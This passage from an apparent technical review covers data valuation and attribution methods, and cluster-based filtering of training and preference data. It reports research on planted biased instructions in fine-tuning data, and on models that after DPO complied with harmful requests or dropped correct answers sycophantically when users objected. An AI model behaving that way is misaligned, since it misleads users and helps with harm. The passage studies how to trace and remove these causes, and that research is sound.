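Here λ is the ratio of retraining noise to the variance between subsets, and R is the number of retrainings per subset. With the usual five retrainings, even a perfect method would reach a rank correlation of only 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The maximum for GPT-2 is 0.96, but a leading method, averaged over ten models, reached only 0.46, so most of the shortfall comes from errors in the method.

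Panda and colleagues measured how much the scores themselves vary for a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. They mixed 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden into its fine-tuning dataset and then tried to find them. The standard method, LESS, averages the alignment of gradients over the course of training. Their own method scores each example by how easily a statistical test could tell training steps with the example from steps without it, which takes the whole distribution into account. Over the full dataset, its scores varied 64% less between training runs than LESS scores did. The top-scoring 20% of the data contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for random scores. The results come from only three training runs.

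*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods for language models on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased content, and tracing facts to their sources. No method did best on all three tasks, simpler baselines were sometimes competitive, and the results varied with the design of the test.

Group effects matter early in *pretraining*, when a language model learns from a large body of general text. Yu and colleagues found that selecting documents by their individual influence diverges from the best selection for the group after about a hundred documents, fewer than a model processes in a single training step. They trained a model briefly on each of 80,000 pairs of documents and measured the joint effect. For some pairs, such as two passages with conflicting views about the role of teachers, it was smaller than the sum of the individual effects. It was larger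 for others, such as a problem that requires the greatest common divisor and a text that defines it.

A smaller model learned from these pairs to predict how much a document would add to those already selected. The table gives the average score on 22 tasks.

| Selection method | Model with 412 million parameters | Model with 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| Individual influence | 22.3 | 30.3 |
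| Group influence | 23.5 | 30.7 |

Without the term for relationships between documents, the smaller model lost more than a third of its gain over random selection. For the larger model, group selection led individual selection by only 0.4 points, which may not be a real difference.

Yu and colleagues divided the documents into 10,000 clusters only to save time. Documents interact mainly with others in the same cluster, so the computer can ignore the remaining pairs. Each document still has its own score, which is its predicted influence adjusted for its similarity to documents already selected. An unusual document therefore doesn't get a bad score because of its neighbours, as it would under complete pooling. Its score does depend on the order of selection, since the first of two near-duplicates gets most of the credit. *Shapley values* avoid this by averaging an example's contribution over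 many possible orders.

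## Dividing a cluster's credit among its members

The deletion tests above used attribution scores to decide which examples to keep. Companies that buy data or train a model together also need scores to decide whom to pay. Both uses require a *data valuation*, a score for how much each example or owner contributes to a model's performance. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of joint work.

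### An average over orders

If training examples are added one at a time, the amount each one improves the model can depend on the order. An example's *Shapley value* is its average improvement over all possible orders. Suppose example A alone raises accuracy by 6 points, B alone raises it by 4, and the two together raise it by 8. If A comes first, A adds 6 and B adds 2. If B comes first, each adds 4. The Shapley values are 5 for A and 3 for B.

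Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- The values add up to the total gain from all the data.
- Two examples that make the same difference to every set of other examples get the same value.
- An example that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If performance is the sum of two measures, each example's value is the sum of its values under the two.

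An exact calculation requires the model's performance on every subset of the data. Twenty examples have more than a million subsets, so researchers sample some of the orders in which examples can be added, or value whole clusters instead of individual examples.

### Eight points in four clusters

In *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) use a dataset of eight points, in clusters of 3, 2, 2 and 1, to show how these values turn out for similar examples. The first point included from each cluster adds 1 to the model's performance, and further points from the same cluster add nothing.

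When points are added in a random order, a point makes a difference only if it comes before the rest of its cluster. A member of the largest cluster, which has three points, has a one in three chance of coming first. The *Banzhaf value*, which is related to the Shapley value but takes less computation, averages a point's contribution over all subsets of the other points. A member of the largest cluster makes a difference only in subsets that contain neither of the other two members, which are a quarter of all the subsets.

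| | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each point in the cluster of 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Each point in the clusters of 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The single point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for all eight points | 1 | 4 | 3.75 |

Leave-one-out influence gives credit only to the single point, because every other point has a substitute.

The Shapley values make sense as payments, since three owners with interchangeable data split the value that any one of them could have supplied. They do reward copying, because an owner in that cluster who submitted a second copy under another name would raise their own total from 1/3 to 1/2 and cut the other two from 1/3 to 1/4 each. The values fail as a guide to what to delete. A developer who removes the lowest values first deletes all three points of the largest cluster. The first two deletions are harmless, but the third lowers performance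 from 4 to 3 while both clusters of two still contain a redundant point. Keeping one point from each cluster would have allowed four deletions without lowering performance.

The mistake comes from treating the values as fixed. After one member of the cluster of three is deleted, the remaining two are worth 1/2 each, and after a second deletion, the last member is worth 1. Recalculating the values after every deletion would give the best order here, but it would be far too slow for a real dataset.

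Brajovic and colleagues also consider a test set with the same mix of clusters as the training set. The clusters are then worth 3, 2, 2 and 1, and every point has a Shapley value of 1, so deleting points by value is the same as deleting them at random.

Better estimates of the values do not help. On CIFAR-10, Brajovic and colleagues estimated Banzhaf values from 1,000 trained models and again from 10,000. Deleting data according to either set of values beat random deletion until about half the data was gone. After that, the values from 10,000 models, which should have been more accurate, did much worse than random deletion, while those from 1,000 models stayed slightly ahead of it.

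### A cap on repeated influence

Their correction, CDVM, estimates how much each training example helps with each test example. It then chooses a set of a given size to keep. In its simplest form, it maximizes

the sum over test examples of min(total influence of the kept examples, κ)

The cap κ limits how much a test example can count. Once the kept data cover that test example well enough, more examples of the same kind add nothing.

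The cap κ must be low enough to keep the method from deleting the largest cluster. Suppose each of the eight points has an influence equal to its Shapley value on the test examples of its own cluster. With κ = 1/3, the best four points to keep are one from each cluster. With κ = 1, the method would keep the single point and three from the clusters of two, and delete the largest cluster. The rule of thumb recommended by Brajovic and colleagues gives a cap of 1.5 here, which is too high to have any effect. On their real datasets, though, the rule did almost as well as a search over settings.

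CDVM was tested on six datasets, each cut to 1,000 training examples, with between 5% and 30% of those examples kept. The table shows test accuracy when 50 examples were kept.

| Dataset | Banzhaf values | Random deletion | CDVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomao | 66.4% | 78.9% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.2% | 31.5% | 43.1% |
| POL | 55.7% | 66.8% | 75.2% |
| IMDB | 67.8% | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| Adult | 59.1% | 65.5% | 70.2% |
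| BBC | 80.1% | 84.9% | 93.3% |

CDVM had the highest accuracy in 24 of the 36 combinations of dataset and size, and in 28 after tuning for individual datasets. Some of the margins were tiny, such as on Adult with 30% of the data, where CDVM scored 73.5% and random deletion 73.4%. Another method, designed to change the model's parameters as little as possible, did better on Nomao at five of the six sizes, but took about six hours, while CDVM took under two minutes.

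CDVM selects examples separately for each subset size, because the best 50 examples may not all be among the best 100. Only 0.2% of examples were selected in most runs at every one of the six sizes. Ranking examples by a single score could not reproduce these selections, however accurate the score.

### One value for a whole cluster

Valuing clusters instead of individual points reduces the number of subsets, from 256 for eight points to 16 for four clusters. In the example above, each cluster is worth 1, and splitting that value equally among its members gives the Shapley values in the table, so the shortcut introduces no error.

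Equal division works there because the members of a cluster are interchangeable, so they deserve equal shares, and because what one cluster adds does not depend on the others, so the cluster's total is right. Interchangeability is not enough by itself. Suppose a model needs any two of three identical datasets, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the algorithm puts two of them in one cluster, that cluster is sufficient for the model and gets all the credit. Its members receive 1/2 each, and the third owner gets nothing for the same data.

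Equal splitting also fails when members differ. Suppose a cluster is worth 8 and its four members contribute 4, 4, 4 and −4, with no interaction between them. An equal split gives each member 2, so the three useful members get half of what they contributed, and the fourth gets positive credit for making the model worse. The cluster's positive score also hides that removing the fourth member would raise the cluster's worth to 12. A rare contributor can lose even more. If one owner contributes 5.5 and nine others contribute 0.5 each, an equal split gives everyone 1, less than a fifth of what the first owner contributed.

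An earlier method called EcoVal values clusters of similar data points and then passes each cluster's value on to its members, according to *Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026). In *From Points to Coalitions*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) do this through several levels of ever smaller clusters. They give each smaller cluster credit in proportion to what it achieves alone, counting negative results as zero. At the lowest level, they calculate exact Shapley values, or split the credit equally if a cluster is still too large.

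The proportional rule would divide credit for contributions of 4, 4, 4 and −4 by giving the useful members 2.67 each and the harmful one nothing. The useful members get more than the 2 each they would get from an equal split, but less than the 4 they each contributed, because the harmful member lowers the total. The rule also favours duplicates. Suppose two copies of a dataset are each worth 6 alone and 6 together, and a different dataset adds 4. The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 4, but shares in proportion to stand-alone worth are 3.75, 3.75 and 2.5, which gives the least to the owner of the different dataset.

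Xiao and colleagues report valuations up to 100 times faster and accuracy gains of up to five percentage points. Their guarantee for choosing the most valuable examples is relative to an ideal run of the same hierarchy, not to ordinary Shapley values, so it does not cover errors the clustering introduces.

### Paying data owners by their gradients

Cheng and colleagues apply the idea to *federated learning*, in which owners such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. Each owner sends a central server the gradient computed from its own records. Common defences against sabotage discard gradients far from the rest, which also penalizes a hospital with rare cases. Their method, HGS-Shapley, is meant to pay such owners properly. In each round of training, the server takes these steps:

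1. Compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers (2,048 for text) in a way that roughly preserves the distances between gradients.
2. Sort the owners into clusters with similar gradients. With N owners there are about √N clusters, so 1,000 owners form 31.
3. Estimate each cluster's Shapley value from 50 random orders, measuring how much its combined gradient reduces the loss on a *validation set*, a collection of test cases that the server holds.
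4. Divide each cluster's value among its members by how well their gradients align with the validation set's gradient.

For the last step, s is the dot product of an owner's gradient with the validation gradient, scaled to length 1. An owner with a negative or zero s gets nothing. For the others,

share = e^(s/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over members with positive s)

where τ is 0.05. A large τ would make the shares nearly equal, and a small one gives almost everything to the best-aligned member.

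The paper also limits one source of error. Replacing a member's gradient with the cluster's average changes the reduction in loss by at most

Lδ/√(1 − ε)

Here δ is the cluster's radius, the distance from its centre to its furthest member. L is the most that the loss reduction can change per unit change in the gradient, and ε is the distortion from compression. Wide clusters can therefore have large errors. The bound covers only the error from replacing a member with the average, not the division in step 4.

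The next table compares the method's ranking of owners with exact or sampled Shapley values.

| Data | Owners | Rank correlation | Time for HGS-Shapley | Time for exact or sampled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16 | 0.985 | 0.5 seconds | 18,500 seconds (exact) |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 100 | 0.965 | 14 seconds | 19,200 seconds (sampled) |
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 500 | 0.952 | 7 seconds | 9,500 seconds (sampled) |
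| Programming questions (StackOverflow) | 1,000 | 0.941 | 26 seconds | 24,000 seconds (sampled) |

The result for 16 owners is the most convincing because exact values were available. For the larger groups, it is unclear what the ranking was compared with. Nobody could have calculated exact values for 100 owners, and the values sampled from 10,000 random orders have listed correlations of 0.985 to 0.990, not the 1 they would have if they were the benchmark.

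Good clusters are essential. With random clusters on the X-ray data, the correlation fell to 0.15. It fell to 0.45 when all the owners had similar data, because there were no real groups to find. Cheng and colleagues recommend checking how much the owners' data differ, and paying everyone equally if the data differ too little.

### A 148-fold difference in pay

With τ at 0.05, an owner whose alignment is 0.25 higher than another's gets e^(0.25/0.05), or about 148, times as much credit. Cheng and colleagues present this as a strength because it separates outstanding owners from average ones. But it is hard to defend as a measure of contribution, because the loss falls roughly in proportion to alignment for a small training step. An owner at 0.30 therefore contributes about six times as much as one at 0.05. In a cluster with one owner at 0.30 and nine at 0.05, proportional shares would give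 the first owner 40% of the credit, while the formula gives that owner 94%.

The published tests provide little evidence on how to divide credit within a cluster, since most of them concern the order of owners. On the X-ray data, the exponential rule had a rank correlation of 0.958, compared with 0.890 for dividing in proportion to alignment and 0.780 for nearly equal shares, which is some evidence for the exponential rule. But all three rules put the well-aligned members of a cluster in the same order, so the differences must come from comparisons between clusters. Within a cluster, a rank correlation cannot distinguish paying someone six times as much from paying them 148 times as much. The paper also reports small average errors in the values, but these values cannot be shares of the total, because the listed error for paying 1,000 owners equally is 0.49 per owner.

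The exponential also magnifies chance differences between owners, whereas shrinkage reduces them. If chance moves each measured alignment by about 0.05, two identical owners will typically differ by 0.07, enough to give one of them four times as much credit as the other. These differences may even out over many rounds, but the effect of deliberate exaggeration would not. An owner with an alignment of 0.25 who reported twice the true gradient would raise that alignment to 0.50 and receive 148 times the weight, unless the change moved that owner to another cluster. The paper's theory does not cover strategic reporting. Its experiments include saboteurs who inflate the part of their gradient that matches the validation set, and the method still gave them a tenth as much credit as the owners with rare data.

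Nor does the division use the amount of data behind a gradient. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026), the value of one owner among many is approximately

(size of dataset / average size) × c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1))/I

where I is the number of owners and c measures how far the owner's data differ from everyone else's in ways that improve the model. An owner with 10,000 records should thus get about 100 times as much as one with 100 records of the same kind. If their gradients are equal and they are in the same cluster, HGS-Shapley pays them the same.

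The division of credit also depends on what the validation set covers. Suppose a hospital with rare cases has an alignment of 0.30 and another member of its cluster has 0.05. The first hospital then gets 148 times as much credit as the second. If the validation set contained no patients with the rare disease, the figures might be 0.05 and 0.15, and the first hospital would get about a seventh as much as the second. In the X-ray test, ten of the 100 owners had exclusive access to images of at least one condition found in under 1% of cases, and their values exceeded those of other honest owners in about 99% of pairs. But the server's validation set was a tenth of more than 224,000 X-rays, which can include plenty of rare conditions. A server with only a few hundred common cases could give too little credit to the owners the method is meant to protect.

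### Steadier values without clusters

Some of the instability in Shapley values comes from sampling too few orderings of the examples, and developers can reduce it without pooling. Wu and colleagues group the sampled contributions by the number of examples already in the training set, and take more samples at the training set sizes where contributions vary most. The estimates remain correct on average for every example, so unusual ones are not pulled toward their neighbours.

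Another kind of instability comes from the other data. An example's value can change a lot when it moves from one dataset to another, which makes it hard to sell at a fixed price. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, define its value as the average Shapley value over many datasets drawn from the same population. They prove that, if the performance measure responds smoothly to changes in the data,

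difference between two examples' values ≤ a constant × the distance between the examples

A developer can therefore value a random subset and predict the values of the rest from their features. Combining this with sampling that favors smaller training sets reduced the computation needed to value 50,000 CIFAR-10 images by a factor of 500.

A population average can still be wrong for one buyer. Someone who already owns a point from the three-point cluster above gains nothing from another, whatever its average value. Ghorbani and colleagues simulated a broker selling data to buyers who each held 100 or 500 examples of their own. The broker's and buyers' rankings generally agreed well, but the correlation was only about 0.6 in some cases. Prices for whole sets were more reliable than prices for single examples because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled.

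Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Valuation by Leveraging Global and Local Statistical Information*, smooth the values directly. Their method, GLOC, fits values to the performance of models trained on many random subsets, with one penalty for large values and another equal to

the sum over neighbouring pairs of similarity × (difference in value)²

The similarity is positive for neighbours with the same label, which pulls their values together, and negative for neighbours with different labels, which pushes their values apart. A mislabelled photograph therefore does not take on the value of the correctly labelled ones around it.

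On 12 datasets, GLOC's mean squared error was between 6 and 206 times smaller than that of AME, the method it builds on. The contribution of the neighbour penalty varied by dataset. Removing it made the error 17 times as large on CIFAR-10, but only 1% larger on MiniBooNE, a physics dataset. These errors are averaged over examples, so they do not show how accurate the estimates were for rare ones. But the pull toward neighbours' values weakens as similarity falls, so the value of an example with no close neighbours depends more on its own measured effect than it would if the cluster's credit were split equally.

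An institution's data can also be valued by adding up the values of its individual data points. In *Scalable Data Point Valuation in Decentralized Learning*, Pandl, Huang and colleagues (2023) replace the last part of a trained model with a rule that classifies each case by its nearest neighbours. Exact Shapley values for single data points are quick to calculate for such a rule. They reject valuing institutions first and then dividing each institution's value among its data points, because that misses what one institution's data add to another's.

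The summed values had a cosine similarity of 99.97% with the institutions' actual Shapley values, both when the institutions had similar data and when they did not. The best earlier methods reached 99.3% and 97.3%. After rescaling, these similarities correspond to overall errors of about 2.5% for the new method and 12% and 23% for the earlier ones. Identical records get the same value whoever holds them, and a larger dataset gets more credit without any special rule. However, the institutions have to share a numerical summary of every record, whereas HGS-Shapley needs only one gradient from each owner.

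## Choosing and filtering alignment data by cluster

The scores in the last two sections mostly measure how data affect a model's accuracy. Developers also score data to control how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or tells users only what they want to hear. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example answers. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), it learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, so the model learns to help with crimes if the preferred answers do.

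A developer can look for such pairs by having another language model read each one, by computing influence from gradients, or by using a *direction* in the model's activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes text, and a direction is a pattern in them that accompanies a trait, such as compliance with harmful requests. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, argue that a single reward combines many goals, so a model also learns traits that merely correlate with preferred answers, such as heavy formatting or flattery. A developer who has a direction for each trait can check the data for those traits before training. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple scores based on directions approximate a form of influence function in less than a tenth of the time.

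Another way to save computation is to score a sample from each cluster and apply the average to the rest. But harmful pairs are often a minority in their cluster, and the average does not identify them.

### A cluster of 1,000 preference pairs

Suppose a clean pair improves a model by 1 point and a harmful pair damages it by 10. A cluster of 1,000 pairs with 50 harmful ones averages (950 − 500)/1,000 = +0.45. A developer who keeps every cluster with a positive average keeps this one, including the 50 harmful pairs. With 100 harmful pairs, the average is (900 − 1,000)/1,000 = −0.1, and the developer drops the cluster along with its 900 clean pairs. If h is the harmful share, the average is

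(1 − h) − 10h = 1 − 11h

which reaches zero at h = 1/11, or about 9.1%. Going from 90 harmful pairs to 91 reverses the decision for all 1,000.

When the only choice is to keep or drop the whole cluster, this rule always picks the better option. Filtering single pairs does much better, even with unreliable scores. Suppose the noise in each pair's score has a standard deviation of 5.5, half the gap between a clean pair and a harmful one. A pair is worth dropping if its probability of being harmful exceeds 1/11. The starting probability is the cluster's harmful share, so the best cutoff score is about −6.3 in the 5% cluster and −4.2 in the 10% cluster.

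| Harmful pairs in the cluster | Total benefit if kept | Total benefit if dropped | Total benefit after filtering single pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 0 | about 740 |
| 100 | −100 | 0 | about 600 |

In the 5% cluster, the filter removes 38 of the 50 harmful pairs and 89 clean ones. In the 10% cluster, it removes 85 of the 100 harmful pairs and 155 clean ones. As in partial pooling, a pair's cluster influences how the pair is judged but does not fully determine the result.

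Scoring only a sample adds another error. If the developer checks 100 random pairs from the 10% cluster, the sample will contain nine or fewer harmful pairs almost half the time, and the developer will then keep the cluster.

Real datasets can be on either side of the threshold. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check two public collections of preference pairs. It judged the preferred answer unsafe in 6.6% of 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF and in 82.2% of 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. With the invented scores above, a developer who treated each collection as one cluster would keep HH-RLHF, with about 3,300 unsafe preferred answers, and drop PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 7,700 safe ones. (An unsafe preferred answer may do less damage than this assumes, since PKU-SafeRLHF's labels mark the safer of two answers, which need not be safe.)

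### Choosing general training data through clusters

Most of the evidence on cluster-based selection comes from training for general ability. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Diversity for Important Data Selection in Pretraining Large Language Models*, describe a method called Quad, which sorts about 600 million documents into 10,000 clusters by meaning. Quad repeatedly samples from the clusters with the highest

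average influence + α√(2 ln N/n)

where n is the number of times it has sampled the cluster and N is the total for all clusters. The second term favours neglected clusters. With α at 0.002 and 10,000 samples in total, it adds 0.0086 for a cluster sampled once and 0.0009 for one sampled 100 times. Quad then keeps only sampled documents whose own influence exceeds 0.0025, so the cluster average decides where to look but does not decide the fate of each document.

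The next table gives average accuracy on nine tasks for models with 1.3 billion parameters. MATES and Qurating both score documents individually. MATES uses a small model that predicts influence, and Qurating uses a large language model's judgments of quality.

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random documents | 41.6% |
| MATES | 41.9% |
| Qurating | 42.0% |
| Random documents from the top 150 clusters | 42.0% |
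| Random documents from the top 500 clusters | 42.5% |
| Random documents from the top 1,000 clusters | 41.7% |
| Quad | 42.9% |

Random documents from the top 500 clusters beat both methods that score single documents, so complete pooling can do better than a crude individual score. But the differences are small, and the result depended on the number of clusters. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result for the top 150 clusters to a lack of variety. They did not compare Quad with an accurate influence score for every document, which would take far too much computation.

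Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *ClusterUCB*, on a smaller fine-tuning dataset. They formed 150 clusters of examples with similar gradients, used the clusters to decide which 20% of examples to score, and trained Llama 2 7B on the best 5% of the dataset. The table shows average results on four benchmarks for two ways of measuring influence. Training on a random 5% gave an average of 32.5.

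| Influence method | Every example scored | 20% scored, chosen through clusters | 20% scored, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 36.3 | 36.8 | 34.6 |
| Dynamic | 38.0 | 37.6 | 36.6 |

Using clusters reduced performance little or not at all. It saved less than four fifths of the computation, however, because forming the clusters required computing every example's gradient once.

ClusterUCB ranks clusters by their average influence plus one standard deviation. If a developer wants examples with an influence above 3, about 16% qualify in a cluster with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, assuming influence follows a normal distribution. Almost none qualify in a cluster with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, yet ranking by average alone would put this second cluster first. For MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ClusterUCB found 77% of the most influential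 examples, compared with 26% for a standard algorithm that looks for the highest average. Some of that gap may come from the bonus that the standard algorithm adds for clusters it has rarely sampled. The bonus may have been too large, because on three of the four tasks the standard algorithm did only slightly better than picking clusters at random.

*CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on clusters. It started with 1,000 clusters of web text, dropped 760 with low average quality ratings and merged the rest into about 20. It then tested 112 mixtures on small models, rather than the final one, to decide how much to take from each cluster. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the best mixture averaged 60.4% on six reasoning tests, compared with 59.4% for the strongest rival method and 57.9% for random selection. The rival methods also set proportions for groups of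 data, so these results do not show whether CLIMB beats scoring documents individually. In the mixture for reasoning, most clusters had weights close to zero, partly because the researchers had biased the search toward such mixtures. They needed a more balanced mixture to train a model from scratch.

### Tracing harmful answers with a probe

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied Olmo 2 7B, an open language model from the research institute Ai2. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers, working with the interpretability company Goodfire, traced this change in three steps:

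1. For 150 such requests, they subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's harmful answer. They averaged the 150 differences into one direction, called a *probe*.
2. For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the probe.

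Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63% on 120 test prompts. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were reversed. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The method scores each training pair separately but pools the 150 examples of the behaviour, so it can miss a pair that resembles only one of them. Xiao and Aranguri therefore also tried comparing every pair with each of the 150 differences and using the highest similarity.

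They used that version in their most successful experiment, which did filter by group. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset. The researchers identified the four whose preferred answers appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs, relative to how many they had written, and dropped every pair that involved any of them. Harmful answers fell by 84%. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing group filtering on preference data, but it probably removed much more data than the single-pair filter. If the 20 models had contributed equally, any four would appear in 37% of the pairs, or about 139,000. The comparison therefore does not show that scores for groups are more accurate.

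Cost is a weak reason to pool data at this scale. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in compute with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with a language model as judge. At the judge's price per item, scoring the 600 million documents in Quad's pool would cost about $800,000, so the case for clusters is much stronger in pretraining.

Xiao and Aranguri also clustered a sample of pairs by their similarity to differences in the model's behaviour. Two of the clusters concerned harmful requests, but the preferred answers complied in one and refused in the other. A method that grouped pairs by subject could easily merge these clusters, and their opposite effects would then partly cancel in the average.

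### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The same method failed on *sycophantic agreement*, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) tested Olmo 3 7B with 1,000 questions and 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Removing up to 60,000 of about 260,000 preference pairs, ranked with a new probe for sycophancy, did not solve the problem.

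The researchers concluded that the cause was spread thinly over data that looked neutral. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one exchange, and a user corrected a fact in just 11. The model did not give in to a false objection in any of those 11. Preferred answers also agreed with users slightly less often than rejected ones did (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one of the two answers accepted a false premise, it was the preferred answer in just 10.6% of cases.

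Which models wrote the answers mattered much more. In about half of the dataset, Qwen3-32B had written every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the preferred and rejected labels were swapped. Across 15 combinations of models, the log of the ratio of sycophancy rates for the two models that wrote the answers explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

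Reversing the labels shows that the contrast between the two writers causes the problem, but not that the cause is spread thinly across the dataset, because reversing them would also work if a few thousand pairs were responsible. Blank and colleagues also found that about 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard 70% of the dataset at random without reducing sycophancy. This result is also inconclusive by itself, because a random 30% of the data would contain about 30% of any harmful pairs, which might be enough to produce the effect.

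The case for a thinly spread cause therefore depends on failed attempts to find pairs that matter more than others. The probe was one attempt, and in another the researchers used a different method to select the 25,000 pairs most likely to teach sycophancy. With Olmo's usual training settings, those pairs made the model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did, although the method did work on a different dataset. The findings cover models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of test.

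### When no cluster is to blame

Suppose a developer divides those 260,000 pairs into 100 equal clusters. DPO raised sycophancy by 20 percentage points, but deleting any one cluster leaves 257,400 pairs, far more than the 75,000 needed for the full effect. Leave-one-out influence is therefore about zero for every cluster. Dividing the increase equally assigns each cluster 0.2 points, which is fair but gives the developer no reason to delete one cluster rather than another. If noise puts one cluster at the top of the ranking, the developer will wrongly attribute an effect of the whole dataset to the pairs in that cluster.

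Grouping answers by the models that wrote them is more useful, because the problem comes from those models. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing similarly sycophantic models to write the preferred and rejected answers. This changes the answers but keeps every subject in the training data.

Deleting a group of examples can also fail to reveal that the group causes a behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with answers from another Gemini model, and the trained model then expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Answers to 734 of the prompts mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts hardly reduced the confusion, but replacing their answers with ones from other models removed it. The team suggests that when a developer deletes the obvious examples, the model still learns the behaviour from related behaviour in the remaining ones.

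In other cases, the behaviour may come from earlier training. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee scored 25,000 fine-tuning examples for their effect on seven behaviours, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% was mostly no better than removing examples at random, whether the scores came from probes, gradients or a language model judge. Training on coding problems alone still produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any chat data brings them out.

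Refusal was the exception, since filtering changed it and coding problems alone did not produce it. Xiao and Aranguri also succeeded with refusal, and their dataset contained many pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one declined. A developer has stronger evidence that a cluster caused a behaviour when its examples visibly teach that behaviour and changing them alters the model more than changing a random group of the same size.

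Even then, the score has to measure the intended behavior. *Concept Influence* reports that ordinary influence functions sometimes attributed behavior to generic clusters about law or tax because those terms appeared in a prompt. For sycophancy, a score that measured agreement would flag many good answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average in three datasets, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. In Blank and colleagues' data, when only one answer endorsed a true premise, that answer was preferred 87.3% of the time.

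Clusters are still useful for discovering problems. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a search of about 260,000 preference pairs for traits that training would strengthen. In its tests, sycophancy hardly changed overall but rose when users asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. Training on another cluster led models to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 notes that few researchers would have thought to test for that. Ai2 had published the individual answers, so Goodfire could inspect the examples behind a cluster and test specific changes.

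### What filters remove by mistake

Rosser and Lee counted filtering errors in a test where they knew which data were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each filtering method then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible for those answers.

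| Method | Risky examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |

Deleting the whole finance source also reduced the rate to 0%. This removed no harmless conversations because every conversation in the source was harmful, which is rarely true of a cluster in real data.

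Filters can remove much more of some collections than others. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compared a gradient filter with a language-model judge, each of which removed 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. The gradient filter removed 41% of WildGuardMix, a collection of safety examples, and the judge removed 44%. These high rates may be justified, because such collections contain many harmful requests, but the filters may also have discarded refusals the model needed. The rates alone don't show which explanation is right. The gradient filter removed 12% of Aya, a multilingual collection, and the judge removed 19%. Both rates are below the overall 20%, which is mild evidence against a general loss of multilingual data, though it doesn't show what happened to any one language.

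Cluster filtering may remove dialects, rare topics and minority viewpoints, but this is an inference from how the methods work. CLIMB's first step could discard an excellent document on a rare subject because its neighbours were poor, but Diao and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. ClusterUCB did well on a test in nine languages, but the researchers had selected data for that test. In the invented 10% cluster, the 900 clean pairs could include every example of a regional dialect in the dataset. Dropping the cluster would still raise the total score by 100, and a benchmark in standard English would not reveal the loss.

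A developer could test for this by reporting removal rates for each dialect and viewpoint, then comparing the retrained model on each with one trained after random removal. Some alternatives avoid deletion altogether. Bhalla and colleagues subtract a trait's score from the reward:

new reward = original reward − λ × trait score

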